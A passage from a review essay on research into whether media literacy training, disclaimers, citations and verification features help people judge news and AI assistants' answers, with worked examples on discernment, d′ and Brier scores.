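Both kinds of training slightly improved discernment, although some of the effects were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Both groups also appeared to search for more information, but the extra searching seems to have improved their judgement only slightly. Similarly, the pupils who left a deceptive website still misjudged it.

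Two weeks later, the trained groups no longer differed detectably from the control group. Discernment had improved in all three groups, including the one without training, so the trained groups had not necessarily forgotten what they learned. Taking the first test may have made people in the control group more careful, or the later news items may have been easier. The training could also have had a lasting benefit that was too small to detect. The trial provides no clear evidence that one session of either kind makes a lasting difference.

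The researchers found no evidence that either kind of training backfired. This matters most for the claim-focused group, since Aslett and colleagues also asked people to do roughly that, look up a claim, and belief in false news rose. The German participants had learned a search strategy, which may have protected them from the worst search results. The two findings may also conflict less than they seem to, because discernment didn't get worse in the two of Aslett and colleagues' studies that compared separate groups.

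On average, training in lateral reading reduced trust in untrustworthy sources, while training in claim-focused search increased trust in trustworthy ones. Either change widens the gap in trust between good and bad sources, but lateral reading is more useful to people who believe too much, and claim-focused search to people who doubt too much. Pfänder and Altay found that people tend to err slightly towards doubt, which is a reason not to neglect the second group.

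Before the training, supporters of populist radical-right parties had the lowest discernment. This analysis was exploratory and did not measure how much people gained from the training.

### Discernment or general scepticism?

Training can appear to work because it makes people doubt everything more, as Hoes and colleagues found with media literacy tips in the United States and Poland. Whether lessons in checking also increase general doubt seems to depend on what they teach.

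*Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* reports the clearest comparison, a preregistered online experiment with 1,336 participants. Some received general warnings about misinformation, and some learned to correct other people's false posts. Others learned to verify news, either by looking for cues in the content, such as unusual formatting, or by consulting outside sources, for example through lateral reading or a reverse image search.

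Among these digital literacy interventions, teaching people to verify, particularly with outside sources, improved discernment more than general warnings or lessons in correcting others. People who learned to look for cues in the content became more sceptical of both true and false news, while those who learned to consult outside sources trusted true news more and false news less.

Diagnosticity, or how well a cue separates true stories from false ones, helps explain this pattern. A person who has just learned to look for odd formatting or emotional headlines will find them in some true stories too. A warning is even less diagnostic, because it applies equally to every story. Checking outside sources can turn up different results for true and false stories, so it can give people a reason to believe a story as well as a reason to doubt it.

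A warning about artificial intelligence had the effect we would expect from this account. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned some of 897 Canadian adults to watch videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. The videos gave no advice on spotting or checking false content. People who watched them were more likely to call news false but no better at telling true news from false.

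Tulin and colleagues avoided the usual measure of discernment because it can rise when people merely become stricter. They used a measure from signal detection theory, a method for separating a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to give one answer. It is usually written d′:

d′ = z(share of true items judged true) − z(share of false items judged true)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the person can't tell true from false at all. Suppose a trusting reader watches a warning and then demands more of every story before believing it:

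| | True news judged true | False news judged true | Discernment | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 1.1 |
| After the warning | 85% | 47% | 38 points | 1.1 |

Discernment rises by 13 points, although the reader is no better at spotting what distinguishes true stories from false ones. The reader believed nearly all the true stories before the warning, so being stricter mostly reduced belief in the false ones. Some apparent gains from media literacy training could arise this way.

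A change in how strict readers were overall can't explain the result for outside sources in the experiment with 1,336 people. Stricter readers would have believed less true news, and more lenient readers would have believed more false news. Those participants believed more true news and less false news, so they must have become better at telling the two apart.

General habits of mind don't seem to replace outside information. In the Swedish study, pupils who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, were more sceptical of both true and false news but no better at telling them apart. Nygren and Efimova also warn that lateral reading can mislead people who know too little about a subject to recognise a good source.

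### Does training affect confidence?

Better discernment doesn't guarantee better calibration. Fendt and colleagues sorted the outcomes in their 64 studies into search behaviour, reasoning, knowledge about sources and credibility judgements, with no category for confidence. Their average of 0.42 therefore doesn't show whether trained people know how reliable their own judgements are.

Nygren and Efimova asked pupils how good they thought they were at evaluating news, but the answers did not predict how well the pupils did. The question measured general confidence in their ability, not how sure they were of each verdict, so it can't show whether the lessons affected calibration.

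Brodsky and colleagues' students also misjudged their own habits. Before the lessons, they reported using lateral reading somewhere between "sometimes" and "often" when they looked things up for school, yet hardly any did so on the test. These reports also didn't predict who would benefit from the lessons, since students who later succeeded on at least one problem had reported about the same use as those who later succeeded on none. People who think they already check their sources may see little reason to change their habits.

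A useful course could still leave people worse calibrated if it raised their confidence more than their accuracy. The risk is particularly high for people who learn to search before they learn to interpret what they find. The students who trusted a climate website because of its oil company funding had followed the procedure and found a relevant fact, so they might reasonably have felt surer of their verdict than if they had never looked. Researchers could test this by asking people how sure they are of each verdict, before and after training, and comparing the answers with how often they are right.

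Lessons also can't help people who don't use them. The tests in these studies told people to evaluate something, but nobody tells them to do that when they are scrolling through the news at home. *Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026), an article for academic librarians, accepts that lateral reading can be effective but argues that it depends too heavily on willpower in the moment. It recommends helping students change which sources they see, so that less of what reaches them needs checking.

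## Do disclaimers, citations and reminders get users to check an assistant's answers?

A reminder beside an assistant's answer costs the developer almost nothing and, unlike a lesson, reaches users when they need it. Experiments provide little evidence that general reminders lead people to check answers, but few recorded whether anyone looked at another source. Most recorded what people thought of an answer, what they intended to do or whether they followed the advice.

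### What developers tell users

In January 2026, the notice in ChatGPT read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information", according to Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues in *AI talking science*. The notice has no information about where to check or how often ChatGPT is wrong.

An assistant can also suggest a check that fits the question within its answer. If a user asks about a painkiller, for example, it could recommend the official leaflet or a pharmacist. Developers shape this behaviour partly through published documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its general-access Claude models. The Model Spec, most of which users and developers can override, includes a principle called "Seek the truth together", which compares the model to "a high-integrity human assistant". Seeking the truth together could well include consulting other sources,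 but these documents set out what developers want from their models and can't show how users respond.

### Do warnings change what people think or do?

Greussing and colleagues showed 508 German adults a chat in which a fictional assistant, ChatAI, answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some participants also saw a disclaimer that ChatAI's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality. The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy they found ChatAI or how credible they found its answers. People's existing attitudes to chatbots made much more difference.

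About 55% of the participants failed a question that tested whether they had taken in the information about data sources. Excluding them made little difference to the result, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that the disclaimer may have been too general, or that the answers fitted what people already believed. The answers were correct, so a fall in trust would have made people more sceptical but no more discerning.

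*Always Check Important Information!* describes three experiments on scientific text written by AI. In the third, people rated the text much the same whether they saw a basic disclaimer or none. Disclaimers that described either AI's strengths or its limitations raised credibility ratings. Perhaps readers took an admission of limits as a sign of honesty.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested whether a warning changes what people do, as opposed to their ratings. In the study, 186 medical students diagnosed three cases and then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for a different diagnosis. Some also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, with advice to check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

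This result is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. The margin of error was wide enough that the warning could have halved the odds of changing a diagnosis or doubled them. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people gave to advice in similar earlier experiments, so a warning had little reliance to reduce. The researchers had made every case ambiguous, so a change of diagnosis was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Among students who kept their first diagnosis, those who saw the warning more often explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT (60%, compared with 51%). That could be a sign of extra thought, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

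A warning that lowers people's trust in AI may still not stop them from believing a particular false claim. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) gave people a misleading article written by AI, in two experiments with 1,223 participants. A simple disclaimer that such material may be misleading had no effect. A stronger message designed to reduce trust in AI-generated information did so, but it did not significantly reduce the article's influence on people's reasoning. Correcting the article's claims worked better.

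### Intending to check and actually checking

None of these studies measured checking. Knor, Reiss and colleagues came closer in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, a 2026 experiment with 1,417 people in Germany. They showed people AI answers to political questions about the 2024 European elections and recorded which answers people chose to verify. It was a conjoint experiment, in which the researchers varied the disclaimer, the cited sources, the answer's accuracy and its topic all at once to separate their effects.

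Knor and colleagues found that neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. The answer's content had more influence, and people were more likely to choose to verify an answer they already doubted. Highly credible sources made people less likely to choose to verify, regardless of how much they trusted those sources. The researchers conclude that verification cues may make people less inclined to scrutinise an answer.

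It can be reasonable to skip a check when a good source has already settled the question, as when a medicines regulator has confirmed that two drugs are safe together. But a user who sees only the regulator's name beside an answer doesn't know whether the regulator's website supports that answer. In the audit of Google's AI summaries described earlier, the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims.

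Yu, Chen and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, a study of 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. Participants saw screenshots of an assistant's answers to an everyday travel or service question and a question about poor sleep. Half of them saw versions with source labels, such as "authoritative source A", and a message saying that the answer might be incomplete and advising people to check authoritative sources and consult professionals where appropriate. On a seven-point scale, the average intention to verify was 4.72 with these cues and 4.41 without them, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

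How Yu and colleagues measured intention may partly explain this difference. They asked whether people would cross-check the information, prefer authoritative sources and consult professionals or experienced people. This is close to what the message had just recommended, so participants may partly have been repeating the advice.

The study also included a small test of behaviour, in which participants could open a panel labelled "source information" after the questions. Of those who had seen the cues, 42% opened it at least once, compared with 27% of the others. The gap was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, such as education (P = 0.07). The panel contained only a brief, neutral text, so participants could not have used it to verify anything. Yu and colleagues treat opening it as a sign of curiosity.

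They also report better "trust calibration", which they measure as intention to rely minus intention to verify. This measure can't show whether people were better calibrated, because none of the answers was wrong. Someone who intended to verify everything and rely on nothing would get the best possible score.

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar studied 477 people who received misinformation from an assistant. Some had no verification feature, some saw only a cue, some could choose to use the feature, and some had to use it. Using the feature made people find the misinformation less credible, which suggests that using it matters more than seeing a cue. However, the experiment used only misinformation, so people may just have become more sceptical in general.

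In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park counted clicks on a "View Source" button. People clicked it for 70% of the answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. The field needs this kind of evidence, but the study was a pilot with six participants. The button was also their only way to check an answer, because the researchers did not let them search elsewhere.

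### How a citation can replace a check

A citation makes an answer easier to check, but it can also make checking seem unnecessary. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant's answers came with either no citations, one or five. A citation was a small number that revealed a web address when participants hovered over it. Some participants got addresses relevant to the answer, while others got addresses the researchers had picked at random from the citations for other people's questions.

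People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Relevant citations increased trust more than random ones, but five citations increased it no more than one.

Participants moved the mouse over citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%, and more than half of the participants who saw citations never did so. The study counted this as checking, but it falls short of verification because it showed participants where the link led without opening the page or comparing it with the answer.

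People trusted answers less when they had checked the citations. They may have lost confidence after noticing irrelevant citations, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation, but they did not randomly assign people to check, so they can't tell which is right. Answers with random citations that people had checked received an average trust rating of 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers without citations. Random citations may therefore stop adding trust once people check them, although this comparison involves few answers.

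*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) supports the main finding with a much larger experiment. Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults search results on nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime. The text came from Google's AI Overviews. Adding links increased people's trust in the AI results and their willingness to share them. Valid links had no more effect than broken or invented ones.

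The likely explanation is that people treat a link as a sign that the answer rests on a source anyone could check. This makes them more confident in the answer before they have checked it, so they have less reason to open the link.

By Bayes' rule, a citation should raise confidence only if right answers have citations more often than wrong ones do. Suppose an assistant is right on 75 of 100 answers and attaches a link to all of them. A user who is 75% sure of each answer has a Brier score of 0.1875. If the links raise the user's confidence to 85% on every answer, the score worsens to 0.1975. The links raise confidence while a general warning lowers it, but they are no better than the warning at helping the user tell right answers from wrong ones.

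However, Blanchard and colleagues describe a large experiment in which people relied less on incorrect answers when the answers included sources. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. A citation could therefore help people who open it but mislead those who don't. Few people checked answers in Ding and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that most people may not open citations, at least when nothing depends on the answer.

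Clicks are also an ambiguous measure of checking, because a person may open a link either out of doubt or because they like the answer and want to read more. Li and Aral found that people who had more trust in AI search results clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results. A developer who saw clicks rise after adding a reminder would therefore not know whether users had become more careful.

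### What users do in real conversations

People in an experiment may pay more attention to an answer than they would at home, or care less about it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, instead examined 489,283 exchanges from everyday use, each made up of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The exchanges came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that people made public, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. The most recent exchanges are from 2025.

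A language model sorted the users' replies. In 368,644 exchanges, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. The user could accept the answer, check it by asking for evidence or confirmation ("What is your source?"), or challenge it by disputing it or proposing a correction. Biswas and Lin call checking and challenging "scrutiny", which occurred in 28.7% of these exchanges.

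That is more scrutiny than one might expect from the experiments, but it doesn't show how often users verify answers. A user who asks an assistant "Are you sure?" is consulting the source they doubt instead of an independent one. A user who corrects the assistant may have looked the matter up, may already know the subject, or may be mistaken.

The records also miss checks that people make elsewhere, because they don't include clicks on sources or visits to other websites. If our user read the painkiller's leaflet, found that the assistant was right and went on to another question, Biswas and Lin would count the answer as accepted. If the leaflet contradicted the assistant and the user never returned, there would be no reply to count. The true rate of checking could therefore be much higher than the rate in the transcripts, and nobody can estimate it from them alone.

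Users scrutinised answers more in some conversations than in others. In the tenth of longer conversations with the most scrutiny, users checked or challenged at least 70% of the qualifying answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing.

About 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained an explicit web address. Both figures are rough. In a small audit, about a third of the apparent appeals to authority were false alarms, and removing those would lower the share to about 21%. Users may also have seen links that the records don't preserve. In the Perplexity records, for example, about 40% of the answers with citation-like wording had no surviving source. Even so, many users probably read that "research shows" something without an easy way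 to find the research.

Biswas and Lin then looked at how users replied to answers with particular features. The table gives relative risk ratios. A value of 1.23 for checking means that the ratio of users who checked to users who accepted was 23% higher when the answer had that feature, after adjusting for topic, length and other factors.

| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
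|---|---|---|
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Suggests checking or seeking confirmation | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Contains a web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refuses part of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Users checked somewhat more often after answers that suggested a check. If 10 users normally checked for every 100 who accepted, about 12 would do so after such an answer. But users also challenged these answers more often, by almost exactly the same amount. This pattern would be expected if assistants tended to suggest checks when their answers were weak or the subject was contentious, since users might have questioned those answers anyway. The researchers did not assign the suggestions at random, so they can't say how much of the extra checking the suggestions caused.

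Users scrutinised answers more when they contained links, which seems to conflict with the experiments in which links raised trust. This is possibly because assistants often supply links after a user has asked for evidence, so the user may have had doubts before seeing the link.

The features of an answer were poor predictors of the user's reply. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a model given only these features scored 0.55. A model given the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.59, which is also poor. People's goals seem to have mattered slightly more than the assistant's phrasing.

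### How often people say they check

Surveys can cover checks users make outside the conversation, but the results vary widely. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked. By contrast, 67% of the 153 frequent chatbot users surveyed in *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) agreed that they double-check information before acting on it.

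The questions and the samples differ. Most of Pyae's participants were students, largely in computing and engineering, and they were asked about information they were going to act on. People may also overstate how often they do something they consider sensible. The American students in Brodsky and colleagues' study said they read laterally fairly often, but hardly any did so when tested.

Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how an assistant's errors had affected them. About half of those who used assistants said their trust had not changed, and 31% reported a significant loss. Some seem to have lost trust when the survey showed them an example of an error. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". This is general scepticism, since one wrong answer had made the person doubt all the others.

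Some participants adjusted their trust to the stakes. One trusted the information completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% if it had to be correct. Taken literally, this is a mistake, because an answer doesn't become less likely to be true when more depends on it. But it may lead to sensible behaviour, because this person would presumably check the answers that matter most.

### General warnings and routine checking

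Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the cues they reviewed, although such warnings are among the easiest for organisations to use. Their evidence includes Kıyak and colleagues' trial and Spearing and colleagues' experiments. In another study they reviewed, a disclaimer reduced overreliance in some conditions but did not generally improve appropriate reliance.

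People using an assistant are usually trying to get something done, such as choosing a product or understanding a symptom, and they seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. An organisation may also weaken its own general warning by advertising the assistant as reliable. Blanchard and colleagues consider telling users where a system tends to fail more promising, but the evidence for this is still limited.

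Court cases also suggest that knowing AI makes errors isn't enough to get people to check its answers. By May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 cases worldwide involving material invented by AI. Some lawyers submitted false citations despite having strong professional reasons to check them. Companies also can't count on users to find the right information themselves. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

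Most warnings work, if at all, by making people doubt an answer. Pyae argues that checking need not depend on doubt, and that people who trust a chatbot can still check its answers routinely, much as writers proofread their work. In Pyae's survey, people's trust in chatbots was almost unrelated to how much they said they checked (correlation 0.01, 95% interval −0.15 to 0.17). One participant who usually trusted the chatbot's answers added, "I always check the response."

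The survey measured trust and checking with one question each, which makes a weak relationship hard to detect. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation became −0.12, which was still not statistically significant. More trusting people could still check somewhat less.

Knor and colleagues found that people preferred to verify answers they already doubted. This need not contradict Pyae's finding, which concerned trust in chatbots generally. A person who trusts an assistant overall can still find one of its answers odd, and that doubt may prompt a check even if general trust has little to do with checking.

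The main advantage of checking routinely is that users don't have to notice that something is wrong, which is difficult when right and wrong answers are equally fluent. A routine can also cover only some kinds of content. In Pyae's survey, 68% of participants said they always verified factual content, 52% said this of numbers and 37% of creative ideas. Someone who always looked up drug interactions would check the painkiller answer however convincing it sounded, but they would still need a source more reliable than the assistant on that question.

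## When users check an assistant's answer, do their accuracy and confidence improve?

A user who checks an assistant's answer can still reach the wrong conclusion, or reach the right one and become too sure of it. Researchers have found that people who check are sometimes more accurate, but it is hard to tell whether checking is the reason. There is even less evidence on how checking affects confidence.

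### What happened when people could search freely

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page. Three of the answers, chosen at random, were right and the other three were wrong. A "Web Search" button opened Google's results for the question, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

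The questions were factual but tricky. One asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer is bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but the chatbot answered Asian elephants, the subject of a better-known 2006 study.

Most people either always searched or never did. On ordinary websites (not chatbots or AI summaries), 82 people checked all six questions, 63 checked none, and 54 checked some. But in their written comments, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong, and only 33 said they always checked. People rarely used the chatbot's own links, which made up about 1% of the ordinary pages they visited.

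People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They searched ordinary websites somewhat more often if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, and much more often if they distrusted chatbots in general. But they rated the difficulty after answering each question and their trust at the end of the experiment. By then, people who searched more had more chances to discover the chatbot's mistakes, so searching may have caused some of the distrust.

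The chatbot's errors still affected people who could search. Their odds of giving a right final answer were about eight times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. Each standard-deviation increase in visits to AI sources, such as other chatbots, was associated with 34% higher odds of a right answer. Visits to ordinary websites had no detectable relationship with accuracy.

Yazan and colleagues think that participants fixed on the chatbot's answer and stopped searching once they found one page that agreed with it. The choice of questions could also explain the result. The researchers looked for questions on which sources conflict and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. The chatbot's errors were therefore not independent of the web's, and someone who had just read "Asian elephants" could easily find websites with the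 same answer. Checking probably works better on topics where sources mostly agree, such as common painkillers.

### Why the comparison between checkers and non-checkers is misleading

Yazan and colleagues suggest that users could verify answers with other AI tools, since people who did so were more accurate. But participants chose whether to check, so those who opened a second chatbot may have been more careful, more skilled or more interested in the questions, and might have been more accurate than the others even without it.

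The researchers' analysis gives some reason to suspect this. They compared people with each other and also compared each person's six answers. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions for which they used more AI sources than usual. If consulting a second chatbot directly improved an answer, we would expect at least slightly higher accuracy on those questions.

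This doesn't rule out a benefit, because people may check most when they are struggling. Suppose someone gets 75% of easy questions right without checking, and checking raises their accuracy on hard questions from 40% to 60%. If they check only the hard questions, they will get 60% of the checked questions right and 75% of the unchecked ones, so checking will appear to lower their accuracy even though it raised it. The same problem could have hidden a benefit from ordinary websites.

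The link between using AI sources and higher accuracy was also clearest when the original chatbot was right. When it was wrong, the link was weaker and not statistically significant. A second AI may therefore have mainly reassured people about good answers, which is useful, but most people who advise users to check want them to catch wrong ones.

The researchers did, however, assign the chatbot's tone at random. Half the participants got a warm version that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large but just missed statistical significance, so warmth may have made people more inclined to agree with anything the chatbot told them. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether they checked its answers.

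### What the confidence ratings show

After each question, participants in the same experiment rated their confidence in their answer from 1 to 10. Those who felt surer were more often right when the chatbot was wrong, but there was no detectable relationship between confidence and accuracy when the chatbot was right. Average confidence varied little between questions, from 7.0 to 8.0. It was 7.5 on the question people got wrong most often, which was about when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right.

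We can't tell from these ratings whether checking made people better calibrated. Participants rated their confidence only once, after any searching they did, so there is no earlier rating to compare. Yazan and colleagues used confidence to predict accuracy and did not test whether people who checked became more or less confident. A rating of 7 out of 10 also doesn't necessarily mean that someone thinks they have a 70% chance of being right.

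### Sources, explanations and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) randomly chose which answers came with sources, which avoided part of the self-selection problem. They asked 308 American adults eight hard questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to real and mostly accurate sources, some with both and some with neither.

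The last two columns below average the results for Theta's right and wrong answers.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Final answers right | Confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 4.7 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 5.4 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 5.5 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 5.7 |

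When Theta gave neither an explanation nor sources, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding only an explanation made people agree more whether Theta was right or wrong, while adding only sources made them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Adding sources also raised people's confidence in their own final answers, even when Theta was wrong. In those cases, average confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.4, although only 32% of the final answers were right. Some people may have become more confident because they had found the mistake, and others because the wrong answer came with links. The average combines both groups, so we can't tell from it whether people became overconfident.

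The random assignment also determined only whether people had sources, not whether they opened them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked whenever they could. As in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people were about equally likely to check right and wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had sources but ignored them. When Theta was right, the figures were 82% and 75%. These gaps may partly reflect differences between people who click and people who don't.

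Even if clicking caused the whole difference, people who opened a source after Theta gave a wrong answer still answered incorrectly 63% of the time, although the sources tended to be accurate. They might have misread the page, opened the least useful of the three links or trusted Theta over what they read. *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses* describes a similar difficulty with medical information. Links to authoritative sources helped its participants, but many still believed two deliberately false statements from ChatGPT, about rare recovery and tremor symptoms.

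People may also check answers less at home than researchers hope, or more when someone is watching. In a small initial study by Kim and colleagues, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, the rate of clicking on sources was 64%. In the larger online experiment, it was 26%.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta's explanation for the question about Brazil began with the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with the self-contradictory explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the consistent ones. The contradictions occurred on only three questions, which may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that careful reading can catch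 some errors without a search, and that most people miss even errors of this kind.

The best way to present an answer also depends on how often the assistant is right. Sources alone led to the highest accuracy in this experiment, but Theta was right only half the time. With sources alone, people were 6.5 points less accurate than with both sources and an explanation when Theta was right, and 8.7 points more accurate when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better assistant, the two formats would lead to equal accuracy when the assistant was right about 57% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, people would get 77% of the questions right with both and 71% with sources alone, because they would reject fewer correct answers when they also saw an explanation.

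### Experiments with only false answers

In "Chat but Verify", Liao and Sundar varied the opportunity to check, from no verification feature to one that people had to use. They also varied how conversational the assistant was, and people trusted the more conversational version more. In an earlier conference abstract, Liao and Sundar reported that using the feature made the misinformation less credible to people and weakened their favourable assumptions about machines.

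One group had to use the feature, so comparing it with the group that had no feature avoids the self-selection problem in Yazan and colleagues' results. But all the answers were false, so general scepticism could still explain the drop in credibility.

Suppose that using a verification button lowers people's belief in an assistant's wrong answers from 70% to 50%. Two groups could both show this result and differ completely on right answers:

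| | Belief in right answers | Belief in wrong answers | Discernment | Brier score if 95% of answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the button | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 0.034 |
| After, with better discernment | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 0.022 |
| After, with general scepticism | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 0.098 |

The button made the second group's Brier score nearly three times as bad. In an experiment that used only wrong answers, the button would appear equally successful for both groups. Even a faulty button that labelled every answer false would appear successful.

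Liao and Sundar's result still matters for people who face misinformation, because general disclaimers often fail to reduce belief in a false answer. To learn whether the feature helps in ordinary use, researchers would need to include correct answers about as often as users encounter them.

### When a check teaches people how far to trust an assistant

Checking a series of answers can show users how reliable an assistant is, and so how much confidence to place in answers they don't check. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied whether people learn this from experience.

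In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then went through five of the questions again with an AI assistant. About half could talk to the assistant, and the rest saw only a one-line hint from it. On the first four questions, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one for the wrong answer. Some students learned the right answer after each question, while others got no feedback.

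The fifth question was the test. The researchers picked the one that each student had been most confidently right about, and both assistants argued for the wrong answer. Among students who talked to the assistant, these shares changed their minds and adopted its answer:

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each question | 67% | 21% |
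| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students relied far more on the more accurate assistant than on the other. Without feedback, their reliance on the two did not differ significantly (38% versus 48%).

Feedback did not help students recognise the helpful assistant's first mistake. The 67% had all been right at first, then changed to a wrong answer with the assistant's help. A good track record is a sound reason to trust an assistant in general, but users can't use it to identify which answer will be wrong. Feedback on past answers can improve users' calibration without helping them judge whether the next answer is right.

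In the first four conversations, when the assistant disagreed with students who received no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. They resisted about half of its false arguments but became no warier of it afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant is unreliable, unless somebody confirms it.

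Feedback was also less effective when people knew little about the question. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the last question was one they had been unsure about. Even after feedback had exposed four errors in a row, the unhelpful assistant persuaded 61% of them. Trust seemed to start high and fall only when people learned of mistakes.

That experiment also measured confidence before and after the last conversation, on a scale where 0% meant a pure guess. Across all the groups, average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, but accuracy did not improve, going from 51% to 47%. On a question with two options, the rise in confidence is equivalent to going from about 60% sure to 88% sure. If everyone had held the average confidence, their Brier score would have worsened from about 0.26 to 0.42. Some of the rise might have occurred anyway, because the researchers had deliberately picked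 questions on which confidence was unusually low. The assistant was also instructed to persuade, and it argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

Jones and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources, so the experiments did not test checking itself. The feedback came from the researchers and was always correct. A user who checks an answer tries to get the same kind of feedback on their own, by less reliable means.

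How well checking works depends on whether it lets the user distinguish a good assistant from a bad one. Suppose a user thinks their assistant is equally likely to be always right or always wrong. They check its answers to four two-option questions with a method that is right 80% of the time, and all four checks agree with the assistant. Each agreement is four times as likely if the assistant is always right (80%) as if it is always wrong (20%). Together, the four agreements give a likelihood ratio of 4⁴, or 256, so the user can be 99.6% sure that the assistant is always right.

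Now suppose that the check often leads to the same pages that misled the assistant, so it agrees with the bad assistant's answers 70% of the time. Each agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 80/70, or 1.14. After four agreements the ratio is 1.7, and the user should be just 63% sure. A user who didn't know the errors were shared would still feel 99.6% sure. Checks like these can increase users' trust in a bad assistant, and the mistake grows as they repeat the checks.

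Users who check only the answers that look odd can also underestimate an assistant's accuracy, even when their checks are correct. Suppose an assistant gets 95 out of 100 answers right, and a user checks the ten strangest and correctly finds that four are wrong. Only 60% of the checked answers are right, so the user might distrust the other 90, although 89 of them are right. Checking a few ordinary-looking answers as well would give the user a better estimate.

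### Overestimating one's own performance

Users who judge an assistant well may still misjudge their own performance when using it. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans worked on 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT and had to send it at least one message about each.

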